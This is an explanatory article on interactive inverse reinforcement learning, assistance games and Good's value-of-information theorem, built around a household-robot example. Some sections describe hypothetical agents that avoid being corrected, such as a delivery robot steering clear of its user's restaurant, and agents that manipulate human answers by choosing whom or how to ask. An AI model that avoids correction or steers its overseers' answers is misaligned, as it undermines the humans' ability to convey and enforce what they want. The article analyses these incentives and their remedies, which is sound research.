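# Interactive inverse reinforcement learning: why a Bayesian agent gains by asking humans what they value, and when asking goes wrong

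## An agent that learns its goal while it pursues it

Interactive inverse reinforcement learning is a problem in AI alignment, the study of how to build AI systems that pursue what people actually want. An agent does not know its own reward function but can learn about it from a human, and it has to earn reward in the meantime. A reward function assigns a number to each course of events, and the agent tries to make that number high. Stuart Armstrong and Jan Leike named the problem in a workshop paper in December 2016. They gave it a full mathematical treatment with Laurent Orseau and Shane Legg of DeepMind in *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (2020).

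The main reason to build an agent that does not know its goal is that people write goals down badly. In *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) repeat a textbook case in which a vacuum robot earns reward for each act of cleaning up dirt, so its best policy is to dump the dirt out and clean it up again, indefinitely. Designers usually start with a simple proxy like this, watch the agent find an exploit, patch the proxy and try again. An agent that learns the reward function from people might spare designers this cycle, especially if a human remains available to correct it.

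### One robot, two possible goals

Suppose a household robot has an hour before its owner comes home, enough time to cook dinner or wash the laundry but not both. The owner wants one of these done but has not told the robot which, so there are two candidate reward functions. The dinner function gives 1 to any evening that ends with a meal on the table and 0 to every other evening. The laundry function does the same for clean clothes.

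At each step, the robot takes an action (such as opening the fridge, starting the machine or sending the owner a message) and receives an observation (such as a camera image or the owner's reply). The sequence of actions and observations so far is the robot's history, and a complete history runs to the end of the episode. A policy is the robot's rule for choosing an action after any history. The environment gives the probability of each next observation, given the history and the latest action. The probability of a complete history is the product of the policy's probability for each action and the environment's probability for each observation.

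The robot represents its uncertainty about which reward function is right with probabilities. Its prior, before it has observed anything, might be 60% for dinner and 40% for laundry. Bayes' rule turns a prior into a posterior by multiplying each prior probability by the probability of the observation under that hypothesis, then rescaling the results so that they add up to 1. Suppose the robot finds a recipe book open on the counter. An owner who wanted dinner would leave it there 80% of the time, and an owner who wanted laundry 30% of the time. The products are 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.48 and 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.12, so the posterior is 80% for dinner and 20% for laundry. Without more evidence, the robot should cook, for an expected reward of 0.8, but one time in five the owner will have wanted laundry.

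### Learning by watching

The classical way to get such a posterior is inverse reinforcement learning (IRL). Hadfield-Menell and colleagues quote Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell's 2000 definition of the problem, which is to determine the reward function an actor is optimising from measurements of its behaviour over time. Ordinary reinforcement learning instead starts with a reward function and learns behaviour from it. In the household case, the robot would study recordings of evenings when the owner did the chores herself and look for the reward function under which she could not have done better.

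Many reward functions always fit the same observed behaviour. One that gives 0 to everything, for example, makes every behaviour optimal, so it fits any recording. Ng and Russell's method computes the constraints that a reward function must meet for the observed behaviour to be optimal. It then chooses among the many remaining functions with a heuristic that favours a wide margin between the observed behaviour and its alternatives. Ramachandran and Amir took a Bayesian approach in 2007. They placed an explicit prior on reward functions and modelled the human as "noisily expert", which means that she chooses each action with a probability proportional to the exponential of its value. She therefore usually chooses good actions but can make mistakes. The recipe book is a simplified example of the same inference.

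Classical IRL also assumes that the human does the task efficiently and for its own sake, as if no robot were there. The robot records the human acting and starts to act only after the recording has stopped, so nothing it does can change the evidence. If the recordings leave the robot at 80 to 20, it stays at 80 to 20, however easy it would be to find out more.

In the mid-2010s, some researchers saw this two-stage scheme as a first sketch of how to align powerful systems. *Post-mortem-ing my earliest ML research paper, 7 years later* describes the "very naive" version, which was to collect a huge database of human behaviour, run IRL on it to recover human values, then train an AI to maximise them. People saw at the time that the plan had many problems. The two lines of work below both start from the idea that the human should still be around when the robot acts.

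### Asking on the job

Suppose the robot can now message its owner, "dinner or laundry?", and read the reply. Asking alone gives the human more to do but changes little else, because the robot can ask during training and finish learning before it acts. *Active Reward Learning from Critiques*, by Cui and Niekum, describes methods of this kind, which ask the user for the right action in the states where the answer is expected to be most informative.

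A robot in a real house will meet many of its doubts only after it has started cooking. A page on Arbital, an online encyclopedia with many entries on alignment, says that people want AI systems to query them when unsure, and that an agent can learn from such exchanges only if it mixes learning with acting. Armstrong and colleagues call this "one life" learning, where the agent learns its reward function while optimising for it. Asking a question is then one of the robot's possible actions. It takes time the robot could spend cooking, so the robot has to judge whether asking is worthwhile. *Active Reinforcement Learning* (Krueger, Leike and colleagues, 2020) isolates that trade-off in a related problem, where the agent sees its reward only when it accepts a fixed penalty for looking.

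An agent that acts while it is still learning its goal can go wrong if it maximises the reward function that best explains the evidence so far and switches when new evidence favours another. In an example from Arbital, a robot must deliver an item and thinks it 60% likely that the user wants it at home and 40% likely that the user wants it at the office. The reward is 1 for the right place and 0 for the wrong one. One of the routes home passes the restaurant where the user is having lunch, and if the robot is going to the wrong place, the user will see it and say so.

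Anyone would want the robot to take that route, but the obvious method sends it the other way. The robot is currently maximising the "home" function, so a correction lowers its expected score. If it passes the restaurant, it expects to end up at home with probability 0.6 and at the office with probability 0.4, for an expected score of 0.6. If it goes by unseen, it is certain to get home and score 1. It would therefore give up as much as 0.4 in expected score to avoid being told what the user wants.

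One repair on the same page, which follows a proposal by Daniel Dewey, is to give the robot a fixed goal. From the start, its goal is whatever all its evidence will support at the end, including evidence it has not yet seen. Only its beliefs about that goal change. The robot then learns from the reply at the restaurant what was worth doing all along, so it has no reason to avoid the reply.

The formalism of Armstrong and colleagues scores an agent in this way. Its central object is the learning process, a rule that says how probable each reward function is, given a complete history. For the household robot the rule might be: if the history contains the reply "dinner", the dinner function has probability 1; if it contains "laundry", the laundry function has probability 1; if the robot never asked, the split stays at 60 to 40. Write P(R | h) for the probability that the rule gives to reward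 function R after complete history h, and P(h | π) for the probability of that history when the agent follows policy π and averages over the environments it thinks possible. The value of the policy is

V(π) = Σ P(h | π) × P(R | h) × R(h),

where the sum runs over every complete history and every reward function. In words, the agent plays out each possible evening, looks up what the rule would by then take its goal to be, and scores the evening by that goal. Cooking without a question is worth 0.6 here. A policy that asks first and obeys the reply usually does better, because each reply comes with the evening that suits it.

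### When the answer depends on the asker

So far the reply has been a plain report of what the owner wants, but a robot that shares a house with people can influence what they tell it. It might ask the owner or her husband, who has different views about laundry. It might ask at noon or at seven, when the owner is hungry. Asking "Shall I use up the salmon before it spoils?" will also get more answers in favor of dinner than a neutral question would.

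The definition of a learning process allows all of this. P(R | h) can be a Bayesian posterior about some fact in the world, but it can also be any other rule that assigns probabilities to reward functions based on complete histories, which include the agent's own actions. Armstrong and colleagues draw this dependence as a causal graph in which the policy affects the reward function through the history. In their running example, a child asks one parent whether to become a banker or a doctor and treats the answer as final. If the parents disagree, the child chooses a career by choosing whom to ask, and an agent that maximises V has a motive to ask the parent whose answer is easier to satisfy.

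Armstrong and Leike had already examined this motive in "Towards Interactive Inverse Reinforcement Learning", a paper at the NIPS 2016 workshop Reliable Machine Learning in the Wild. According to Krakovna's *AI Safety Highlights from NIPS 2016* (2016), the paper studies the incentives of an agent that tries to learn about its reward function while maximising reward, and discusses some ways to reduce the agent's incentive to manipulate the learning. The Future of Life Institute's *The Landscape of AI Safety and Beneficence Research* (2017) listed "interactive IRL" as a variant of IRL in which the agent tries to do both at once.

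*Interactive Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Cooperative Games* (2021) later used the same name for a different problem, in which an agent must work with a possibly suboptimal partner without access to their joint reward function. The partner responds to the agent's policy, and the agent tries to learn the reward function as quickly as possible from the partner's behavior. This problem is closer to the game described next than to Armstrong and Leike's question about incentives.

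### The assistance game

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues presented a different answer to the shortcomings of classical IRL in the main programme of the same conference. They first clarify whose reward the robot should pursue. A robot that watches a human in the morning will infer that the human wants coffee, but it should not come to want coffee itself. Its objective should be the human's reward, whatever that turns out to be, and this objective never changes.

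A cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL) game makes the human a player. A human and a robot act in the same world and receive the same reward, which depends on a parameter θ. The initial state of the world and θ are drawn together from a distribution that both players know, but only the human sees θ. At every step, both players see the current state, choose an action, receive the reward R(state, human's action, robot's action; θ), and see what the other did. For the household robot, θ is either dinner, with probability 0.6, or laundry, with probability 0.4. CIRL games are now usually called "assistance games", the name the podcast AXRP used in 2021 to introduce Hadfield-Menell's work.

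The rules don't mention teaching or asking, but both can arise because the human and the robot share a reward that only the human knows. The human may even do her own task slightly worse to show the robot something about the reward, which classical IRL rules out.

An example from the paper shows how this helps. A human and a robot make paperclips and staples. A paperclip is worth θ and a staple 1 − θ, with θ somewhere between 0 and 1. The human goes first and makes two items in any mix. The robot watches, then makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. Suppose θ is 0.52, so the human slightly prefers paperclips, and the robot starts by treating every value of θ as equally likely.

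If she acts as an expert would with no one watching, she makes two paperclips, worth 1.04 to her. The robot concludes that θ is somewhere above 0.5, estimates it at 0.75 on average, and makes 90 paperclips. These are worth 46.8 to her, for a total of 47.84. Suppose instead that she makes one of each, worth 1. A robot that takes her for an expert will reason that only a person with θ at 0.5 would do that, and will make 50 of each, worth 50, for a total of 51. She gives up 0.04 on her own turn but gains 3.16 overall, even though the robot runs plain IRL in both cases. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that having the human demonstrate like an expert and the robot run IRL is not always the best pair of policies. They found the same in a simulated navigation task. From an expert's path, the robot learned little beyond where the highest reward lay. From a path chosen to teach, which visited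 both high-reward areas, it formed a better estimate of the whole map.

The game is also easier to solve than it looks. When two players each hold private information, finding the best pair of policies generally takes too much computation to be practical. Here the only private information is θ, and the paper shows that the problem reduces to a decision problem for a single agent with a partly hidden state. There is therefore a best pair of policies that depends only on the current state and the robot's posterior over θ. The household robot could forget its history and keep one number, its probability for dinner. The result assumes that the human and robot can coordinate perfectly before she learns θ, and the paper notes that a real system would have to cope with coordination problems.

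The important difference between the assistance game and the learning process of Armstrong and colleagues is when the goal comes into being. In the assistance game, θ is fixed before anyone moves. The robot may or may not learn θ, but no message about salmon will change it. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (2019) therefore classifies CIRL as direct Bayesian learning of the intended reward function, and contrasts it with designs that use the output of a learning process as the reward function. But a fixed θ requires the human to know exactly what she wants before the game begins. An owner who makes up her mind only when the message arrives has no θ for the robot to discover. The 2020 formalism can describe her because it lets her answer create the goal, but this also gives the robot a reason to prefer some answers over others.

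## Why a Bayesian agent gains by asking

Suppose instead that the owner decided what she wanted before she left the house. One of the two reward functions is already correct, and no message can change which one. The robot then has a simple reason to ask, because an answer lets it match its actions to what she wants. Decades before anyone applied this idea to robots, philosophers and statisticians had worked out how much such an answer is worth.

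Suppose the robot in the household example has a third option and now assigns equal probability to the owner wanting dinner and wanting laundry. It scores the evening out of 10. Action a, cooking a full dinner, earns 10 if she wanted dinner and 0 if she wanted laundry. Action b, washing all the laundry, earns 0 if she wanted dinner and 10 if she wanted laundry. Action c, heating some soup and running one small wash, earns 6 either way.

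If the robot doesn't ask, it expects a reward of 5 from a, 5 from b and 6 from c, so it does c. If it asks, and the owner always answers correctly, it does a or b as told and earns 10. The value of information is the expected reward from acting after an answer minus the expected reward from acting without one, which here is 10 − 6 = 4. The robot gains by asking because it no longer has to hedge by doing c, which is never the best choice once it knows what the owner wants.

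### The inequality

The same comparison works for any number of reward functions, actions and answers. Write P(R) for the robot's prior probability that R is the right reward function, R(x) for the reward that action x earns under R, and P(e | R) for the probability that the owner gives answer e if R is right. A robot that acts without asking picks the action with the highest average reward, so it expects

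max over x of Σ_R P(R) R(x).

A robot that asks will hear some answer e, form the posterior P(R | e), and pick the best action by that posterior. It cannot tell in advance which answer it will hear, so it averages over the answers:

Σ_e P(e) × [max over x of Σ_R P(R | e) R(x)].

P(e) is never negative, so we can move it inside the maximum, where P(e) × P(R | e) equals P(R) × P(e | R) by Bayes' rule. The expression inside the maximum is then S(x, e) = Σ_R P(R) P(e | R) R(x), the part of action x's expected reward that comes from the cases where the owner answers e. The robot that asks expects Σ_e max_x S(x, e).

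The value of not asking has almost the same form. Whichever reward function is right, the owner gives exactly one of the possible answers, so the parts S(x, e) of an action add up over the answers to its whole expected reward. The robot that does not ask therefore expects max_x Σ_e S(x, e). The two expressions differ only in whether the robot maximises before or after it adds, and

Σ_e max_x S(x, e) ≥ max_x Σ_e S(x, e).

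To see why, let x* be the best action for a robot that does not ask. For each answer, the best action given that answer contributes at least as much expected value as x*. Summing over the answers gives the inequality.

With an owner who always answers correctly, the parts in the example are as follows.

| Action | Owner answers "dinner" | Owner answers "laundry" | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| a (full dinner) | 5 | 0 | 5 |
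| b (all the laundry) | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| c (some of each) | 3 | 3 | 6 |
| Best in the column | 5 | 5 | 10 |

A robot that does not ask has to choose one row and take its total, while a robot that asks can take the best entry in each column. Ahmed and Salow, in *Don't Look Now*, compare this to a government that wants the highest total income after tax. It can impose one tax regime on the whole country or give each state the regime that suits it best. The state-by-state scheme cannot do worse, because it does at least as well as the national one in every state.

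The two sides are equal when a single action is among the best after every answer the robot might hear. Otherwise asking is strictly better. Skyrms notes in *The Value of Knowledge* that the gain is also zero when the agent is already certain of the result, which meets the same condition because only one answer is then possible. A question has value only if some answer would change what the agent does. Van Roy (2025) gives the example in *Reward Learning* of King Midas, who wished that everything he touched would turn to gold. A genie aware of its uncertainty about the king's reward function could have asked whether he meant food as well. That question would have been very valuable because a "no" would have changed what the genie did.

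The inequality holds only in expectation, so asking won't improve the outcome every time. If the owner sometimes types the wrong word, the robot may give up a guaranteed payoff of 6 for a dinner nobody wanted.

### Unreliable answers and the price of asking

Suppose the owner's answer is correct with probability q, whichever chore she wants. If q is 0.8, cooking contributes 0.5 × 0.8 × 10 = 4 through the answer "dinner", while washing contributes 1 and the hedge still contributes 3. The robot does best to follow the answer, and by symmetry it expects 8 in all. In general, following the answer earns 10q and ignoring it earns 6, so a robot that asks expects the larger of the two. An answer that is right 80% of the time is worth 2, and an answer that is right 60% of the time or less is worth nothing. (This takes q to be at least one half. If the robot knows that the owner is wrong more than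 60% of the time, it can profit by doing the opposite of what she says.)

The threshold can be explained with a graph of the best expected reward the robot can get without further information at each value of p, its probability for dinner. From p = 0 to p = 0.4 the robot does the laundry, and its expected reward falls from 10 to 6. From 0.4 to 0.6 it hedges, and the reward stays at 6. Above 0.6 it cooks, and the reward rises back to 10. The curve is convex, which means that a straight line between any two of its points never passes below it.

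An answer moves the robot to a new p, and by Bayes' rule the possible new values average out to the old one. If q is 0.8, the robot moves from 0.5 to either 0.8 or 0.2, and the curve rises from 6 to 8 in both cases. If q is 0.6, the robot moves to 0.6 or 0.4, the two ends of the flat stretch, so it gains nothing because the curve is still at 6.

Frank Ramsey drew a curve of this kind in an unpublished note from the 1920s, which Skyrms reproduces. Ramsey's agent sets continuous controls instead of choosing from a short list of actions, and under his assumptions the curve then has no flat or straight stretches. He also considered inconclusive evidence, such as an unreliable answer, which is worth something to this agent unless it is wholly irrelevant. In the household example, some answers are worthless because the robot has only a few actions to choose from. If it could divide its hour in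 any proportion, and the best division were slightly different at each p, even the answers of an owner who is right 55% of the time would be of some use.

The value of asking depends on the robot's prior as well as the owner's reliability. Suppose the owner is again right 80% of the time, but the robot already thinks dinner is 90% likely. If she answers "laundry", its probability for dinner drops to 0.18 / (0.18 + 0.08), or about 69%, so it still cooks. Because the robot cooks whichever answer she gives, it gains nothing by asking, whereas an undecided robot gained 2.

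The examples so far have ignored the time lost by asking and the annoyance to the owner. If these lower the robot's payoff by k, it should ask when the value of the answer is greater than k. In the original 50–50 case, a perfect answer is worth asking for if k is below 4. An answer that is right with probability q is worth asking for if 10q − k is more than 6, so when k is 1 the owner has to be right more than 70% of the time. Ronald Howard put the theory in terms of prices in his 1966 paper "Information Value Theory", in which a construction company bidding for a government contract has to work out what inside information would be worth to it. The calculation is harder when the robot can ask several questions, each with its own k.

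### Good's theorem

The inequality is usually named after I. J. Good, a British statistician who proved it in a 1967 note, "On the Principle of Total Evidence", in answer to a puzzle from the philosopher A. J. Ayer. Torsell (2024) reconstructs the puzzle and the proof in *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence*.

Ayer criticized the view that probability is a logical relation between a statement and a body of evidence. Suppose someone is considering a bet on a horse called Eclipse. A win has one probability given only that the champion jockey will ride Eclipse, and another given everything known about the race. On the logical view, both figures are correct for their own evidence. Everyone would rather bet on the figure based on more evidence, but the logical view gives no reason to prefer it.

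Good's reason was practical. A decision-maker who satisfies Leonard Savage's 1954 axioms of rational choice maximises expected utility by her own degrees of belief. Good showed that she always expects to do at least as well if she makes a free observation before choosing. This does not quite answer Ayer, who asked about evidence the bettor already has, whereas Good's proof concerns evidence she could gather. Good replied that evidence in hand is like a written record, and that looking something up in it is itself an almost free observation.

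Graves (1989) distinguishes more sharply between whether to use all the evidence an agent has and how to value evidence it could acquire later. The first question can be settled at a single moment, but the second involves time, because the agent has to predict how it will think and act after the evidence arrives. A robot deciding whether to send a message faces the second question, and some of the exceptions below arise when its prediction is wrong.

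Good had several forerunners besides Ramsey. Savage proved a version of the theorem in his 1954 book, and Good credited later textbooks by Raiffa and Schlaifer and by Lindley. Torsell adds Janina Hosiasson, a logician from Warsaw who published a closely related argument in 1931 after a year in Cambridge. One of her examples is a playing card drawn from a full pack and placed face down. The chance that it is a court card (a jack, queen or king) is 3 in 13. If its back is marked, and one in five marked cards is a court card, the chance is 1 in 5. Hosiasson asked why people are more satisfied with the figure that takes the mark into account. She answered that, over a series of bets, a person's total expected gain is at least as large with more information as with less.

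### An agent that avoids the answer

An agent can be uncertain about its reward function, update correctly on what people tell it, and still prefer not to be told anything. A designer can easily cause this by handling the robot's uncertainty with an average of the two reward functions and making that average the robot's goal. The average gives 5 to a full dinner, 5 to a full laundry and 6 to the hedge. Suppose the robot also revises the average when it hears an answer, so that after "dinner" it will cook.

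Before it asks, the robot predicts all this and scores it by its present goal. If it asks, it will do a or b, each worth 5. If it doesn't ask, it will do c, worth 6. It therefore expects to lose 1 by asking, although the owner would gain 4. No question can raise such an agent's expected score. Its present goal already ranks the actions, so an answer can only leave its choice unchanged or move it to an action that ranks no higher.

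Averaging is harmless as long as no answer is coming. A robot that must act on what it knows now should compare exactly these figures and choose c. The error lies in how it values its actions after an answer. Write x_e for what the robot will do after answer e. The correct value of asking is

Σ_e P(e) Σ_R P(R | e) R(x_e),

and the badly built robot computes

Σ_e P(e) Σ_R P(R) R(x_e).

The agent uses its prior where it should use its posterior. In effect, it assumes that the owner's answer is unrelated to what she wants, so it expects to cook dinner if she says "dinner" but still gives even odds that she wanted the laundry done.

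Stuart Armstrong described this failure in a forum post, *Cake, or death!* An agent gives equal probability to two goals, one worth 1 for each cake and the other worth 1 for each death. It can produce one cake or three deaths, and it can first ask its programmer, without penalty, which is better. If it does not ask, it will cause three deaths, which are worth 1.5 by its present mixture of goals. If it asks, half the time it will bake a cake, worth 0.5 by that mixture, and half the time it will cause three deaths, worth 1.5. Asking is therefore worth 1 on average, so the agent does not ask.

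Armstrong fixes this by making the correctness of each goal depend on the world the agent ends up in. In the world where the programmer answers "cake", the cake goal is correct with probability 1, and the agent values its cake at 1. In the world where he answers "death", it values three deaths at 3. Asking is now worth (1 + 3) / 2 = 2, which is more than 1.5, so the agent asks.

For the household robot, the same remedy is a conditional goal that scores the evening by the dinner function if the owner wants dinner and by the laundry function if she wants laundry. The goal is D × R₁ + L × R₂, where R₁ and R₂ are the dinner and laundry functions, D is 1 if she wants dinner and 0 if not, and L is 1 − D. This is a fixed goal of the kind Dewey proposed, so the robot revises only its probability that D is 1. If no answer is coming, the robot expects 5, 5 and 6 from its three actions, as it did with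 the average. If a correct answer is coming, it expects 10.

The delivery robot that avoided its user's restaurant made a related mistake, which averaging would have reduced but not eliminated. At the same 60–40 odds, a robot that pursued the average would score a delivery at home as 0.6 and one at the office as 0.4. Its expected score is 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.52 if the user sees it, and 0.6 if the user doesn't. It would therefore still take the other route, though it would give up less to do so.

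How well the conditional goal works depends largely on how the designer defines D. If D is 1 whenever the owner says "dinner", a new problem arises when the robot can influence what she says. Armstrong's post describes an early form of this problem.

### What the theorem takes for granted

Skyrms states the assumptions that Good left implicit. One is that making an observation does not change what is being observed or the options that remain afterwards. He illustrates this with an Abbott and Costello film in which Costello has to keep a match dry until a crucial moment. When the moment comes, Costello is sure the match is dry because he has already lit it to check, using it up. For the household robot, the assumption holds if the owner already knows what she wants, asking does not change it, and dinner and laundry are both still possible when she replies. It fails if she makes up her mind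 only when the message arrives.

The agent must also expect to handle the answer properly, by updating on it with Bayes' rule and then choosing the best action. Skyrms imagines a prisoner who is sure his captor will implant a brain worm that makes him believe the opposite of whatever an experiment shows. He also imagines a compulsive loser who draws the right conclusion from the evidence and then picks the worst action. Neither has any reason to want the experiment.

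The answer does not have to be clear-cut. The owner might mumble something over a bad phone line that raises the robot's probability for dinner from 50% to 80%, even though the robot could not write down what it heard. Graves extended Good's proof to evidence of this kind, and Skyrms went further and reduced the requirement to a single condition, which he calls M. Under M, the agent's present probability for dinner, given that its later probability will be 80%, must also be 80%. This means the agent must regard the coming change in its beliefs as learning. The later probabilities then average out to the present one, which, together with the convex curve, is enough to prove the theorem.

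Skyrms gives Ulysses as an example of someone who fails the condition. Ulysses expects the sirens' song to convince him that the rocks are safe, but he now thinks they are dangerous even supposing that he will be convinced. He is right to arrange not to hear the song, and to have himself tied up in case he does.

The theorem also depends on how the agent evaluates its own actions. Good followed Savage in separating the state of the world from the agent's actions. The theorem can fail in evidential decision theory, where an agent rates an action by how good the news would be that it had taken that action. Skyrms's example is a version of Newcomb's problem. A visible $1,000 sits next to a closed box, and the player may take the closed box alone or both. The closed box holds $1,000,000 if a fairly reliable predictor expected the player to leave the $1,000 behind, and nothing otherwise.

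Suppose the player may look inside the closed box for free before choosing, and the predictor predicts people who get this offer just as reliably. An evidential agent knows that after looking it will take both boxes, whatever it sees. Taking both is evidence that the closed box is empty, so the agent declines to look. Skyrms shows that the theorem holds under causal decision theory, in which an agent counts only what its action would cause, provided looking informs the agent about the state of the world and changes nothing else.

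For asking to help, the agent must also eventually act. Skyrms points out that if free information were always available and the decision could always wait, an agent that took every free observation would never decide anything. Each further question looks worthwhile compared with acting at once, but an agent that always asks one more never makes its owner's dinner or washes their clothes.

### Agents that would rather not look

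The best-known exception concerns attitudes to risk. Lara Buchak discussed it in 2010, and Ahmed and Salow give a short version based on the Allais paradox, a pair of choices that the economist Maurice Allais published in 1953. A fair lottery draws a number from 1 to 100. In the first choice, one ticket pays $5 million on numbers 2 to 11, and the other pays $1 million on numbers 1 to 11. Most people choose the $5 million ticket. In the second choice, both tickets also pay $1 million on numbers 12 to 100. The $1 million ticket is now certain to pay, and most people switch to it.

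No one who maximises expected utility can have both preferences, since the extra million is the same for both tickets. Together, the preferences violate the independence axiom, which requires that a preference between two gambles not depend on an outcome the gambles share. Suppose a person with both preferences can find out, for free, whether the number is above 11. If it is, the two tickets in each choice pay the same, and the information is useless. If it is not, the two choices become identical, so she will treat them alike, and in one of them she will be willing to take the ticket she now rejects. She should therefore prefer not to find out when she faces that choice.

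The household robot can be in the same position. In Buchak's theory, risk-weighted expected utility, an agent starts from the worst possible outcome and adds each successive improvement, weighted by some function of the probability of doing at least that well. Suppose the robot uses the square of that probability as the weight. Suppose also that its owner is about to phone and may mention that she is hungry. She would mention it 64% of the time if she wanted dinner and 16% of the time if she wanted laundry.

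There is a 40% chance that she mentions it. If she does, the robot's probability for dinner rises to 80%, and cooking is worth 10 × 0.8² = 6.4, so it cooks. If she doesn't, its probability for laundry rises to 70%, but washing is worth only 10 × 0.7² = 4.9, so it hedges. Before the call, the robot therefore faces an 8% chance of 0, a 60% chance of 6 and a 32% chance of 10, which it values at 6 × 0.92² + 4 × 0.32², or about 5.5. It does better by letting the phone ring and hedging for a certain 6. A robot that maximised expected reward would answer, because cooking if she mentions it and washing if she doesn't would earn 7.4 on average.

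One reply is that people with such preferences can be exploited. A bookmaker who knew a person's preferences could charge her a dollar to withhold the information, and she would end up paying for a ticket she could have had for nothing. On this view, the exception only shows that the risk-averse agent is irrational. Ahmed and Salow list several answers. One is that such bookmakers do not exist. Another is that the free ticket was never really available to her, because she knew she would not choose it once she had the information. A third, held by some philosophers, is that a person's choices at different times need not fit together to be rational.

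Maximising expected utility does not always seem a sensible way to handle risk, either. A person with diminishing returns to money who always refuses an even bet to win $110 or lose $100 must, if she maximises expected utility, also refuse an even bet to lose $1,000 or win any sum. Ahmed and Salow leave the matter open. For an artificial agent, the choice is partly the designer's. Good's theorem applies to agents built to maximise expected reward, as those in this literature are. A designer who adds caution of Buchak's kind may make the agent avoid free answers.

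A similar problem affects agents that hold a range of probabilities instead of a single one, as a Bayesian would. Good raised it himself in 1974 and credited Isaac Levi and Teddy Seidenfeld. Suppose the hedge is worth only 4 and the robot is sure the odds are even, so it would cook for an expected 5. A neighbour now offers a free opinion on what the owner wants, but the robot has no idea whether he is right 0% of the time, 100% of the time or anything in between. Whether he says "dinner" or "laundry", the probability that the owner wants dinner may then be anything from 0 to 1. If the robot judges each action by its worst case over that range, cooking and washing are now worth 0, so it settles for the hedge, which is worth 1 less than it expected from cooking before it heard the neighbour's opinion.

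A robot that assigned a single probability to the neighbour's reliability, even a rough guess, would not expect to lose this way. According to Ahmed and Salow, many decision rules proposed for imprecise probabilities violate independence and so produce cases like this one. Other rules satisfy independence and may allow a weaker form of the theorem.

Their new exception does not depend on caution or vagueness. Someone glances at an unmarked clock with a single hand that can point in any of 60 directions. The glance rules out every position except the true one and its two neighbours. For 60 cents she can buy a bet that pays $1 if the position is odd, or one that pays $1 if it is even. If the hand is at 53, she is left with 52, 53 and 54. Two of these are even, so she buys the bet on even and loses 60 cents. She loses in the same way wherever the hand points, so she would have done better not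 to look.

Good's proof fails here because he assumed that each possible observation rules out all the others, whereas what she learns at 53 overlaps with what she would have learned at 52. Critics can reply that people always know what their evidence is, in which case she could work out that the hand is at 53. They can also reply that a glance would leave her most confident in the middle position, and that if she were confident enough, she would buy the winning bet. Ahmed and Salow argue only that neither point is obvious. A robot that can read the owner's typed reply back from memory does not have this problem, because the replies "dinner" and "laundry" do not overlap.

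Ahmed and Salow propose a principle that holds in all these cases, which they call Conditionality. A rational agent will make its action depend on the answer to a question whenever it can do so without sacrificing anything. The agent chooses among all the ways its action could depend on the answer, including doing the same thing whatever the answer is. Because these include every option it had before, its best option cannot be worse than it was. The risk-averse robot can pick up the phone without loss if it can commit beforehand to hedge regardless of what the owner says.

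An agent can make its action conditional on the answer without learning the answer. In Ahmed and Salow's example, a bettor programs a computer to place a bet that depends on what a coin is made of, which she may never find out. The household robot could likewise fill the oven and load the washing machine, then let the owner use her phone to start whichever one she wants.

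## Which question to ask, and when another is not worth its cost

So far the robot has had one question to consider. In a real house it could ask hundreds, from "dinner or laundry?" to "how much salt?", and each would take some of the owner's time. The robot needs a way to pick the best question and to recognise when none is worth asking.

### Scoring the questions

The simplest method applies the comparison behind Good's theorem to each question in turn. The robot starts with its current probabilities for the reward functions and a list of possible questions. For each question, it takes these steps:

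1. Use a model of the owner to predict how likely she is to give each answer.
2. Work out the posterior after each answer with Bayes' rule.
3. Find the best action under each posterior.
4. Average the expected rewards of those actions over the answers, then subtract the expected reward from acting now and the cost of the question.

The robot scores each question Q by its value of information minus c(Q), the cost of asking it, measured in the same units as reward. If any question scores above zero, the robot asks the highest-scoring one, updates on the answer and repeats. Otherwise it acts. Cohn, Durfee and Singh proposed a measure of this kind in 2011 for choosing which actions to ask about, according to Cui and Niekum.

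The first step needs the probability of each answer under each reward function. The earlier examples assumed an owner who is right 80% of the time, whatever the question. Real people make more mistakes when the options are close, and the usual model allows for this. It describes a noisily rational, or Boltzmann-rational, human. If the robot offers her several options, and option i is worth R(i) to her, she picks it with probability

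P(i | R) = exp(β R(i)) / Σ_j exp(β R(j)).

The number β sets how reliable she is. At β = 0 she picks at random, and as β grows she gets closer to always picking the best option. Ramachandran and Amir's "noisily expert" demonstrator follows the same rule when choosing actions.

Suppose β is 0.2, with the same even odds and payoffs as before (10 for the right chore, 0 for the wrong one and 6 for soup with a small wash). The robot asks whether the owner would like a full dinner or all the laundry done. The two options differ in value to her by 10, so she picks the one she wants with probability 1 / (1 + exp(−0.2 × 10)), or 88%. If she picks dinner, the robot's probability that she wants dinner rises from 50% to 0.44 / (0.44 + 0.06) = 88%. Cooking is then worth 8.8, so the question is worth 8.8 − 6 = 2.8 before subtracting the cost of asking.

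The robot could instead ask whether she would like a full dinner or the soup and small wash. An owner who wants dinner prefers the full dinner by only 4, and picks it 69% of the time. An owner who wants laundry prefers the soup and small wash by 6, but still picks dinner 23% of the time. If she picks dinner, the robot's probability that she wants dinner rises to 75%, and it cooks. If she picks the soup and small wash, its probability that she wants laundry rises to 71%, and it does all the laundry, even though that wasn't one of the options. On average it earns 7.3, so this question is worth 1.3. If asking costs 2, the robot should ask the first question but not the second. These numbers depend on the model, and a robot with the wrong β will misjudge both what her answers mean and how much they are worth.

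### Questions that only help together

This method can stop too early, because it scores each question as if the robot had to act right after the answer. Suppose the robot knows that its owner wants dinner but not which one. She might want fish or chicken, mild or spicy, and all four combinations are equally likely. The right dinner earns the robot 10 points, any other full dinner earns 0, and soup earns 6 whatever she wants. Each question loses the robot 1 point, and she always answers correctly.

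If the robot asks nothing, a guess is worth 2.5, so it heats the soup, which is worth 6. If it asks "fish or chicken?", two dinners remain and a guess is worth 5, so it still heats the soup. The answer doesn't change what the robot does, and asking subtracts 1, so the question scores −1. "Mild or spicy?" also scores −1. The robot therefore asks nothing and earns 6, when it could have asked both questions, cooked the right dinner and earned 10 − 2 = 8.

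A designer could fix this case by adding "which of these four?" to the list, but the number of combined questions grows quickly. The general solution is to count the option of asking again as part of what an answer is worth. Write b for the robot's current probabilities, b_e for its probabilities after answer e, and V(b) for the most it can expect to earn from b onwards. Then V(b) is the larger of two values:

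- act now: max over x of Σ_R b(R) R(x)
- ask first: max over Q of [Σ_e P(e | Q, b) V(b_e) − c(Q)]

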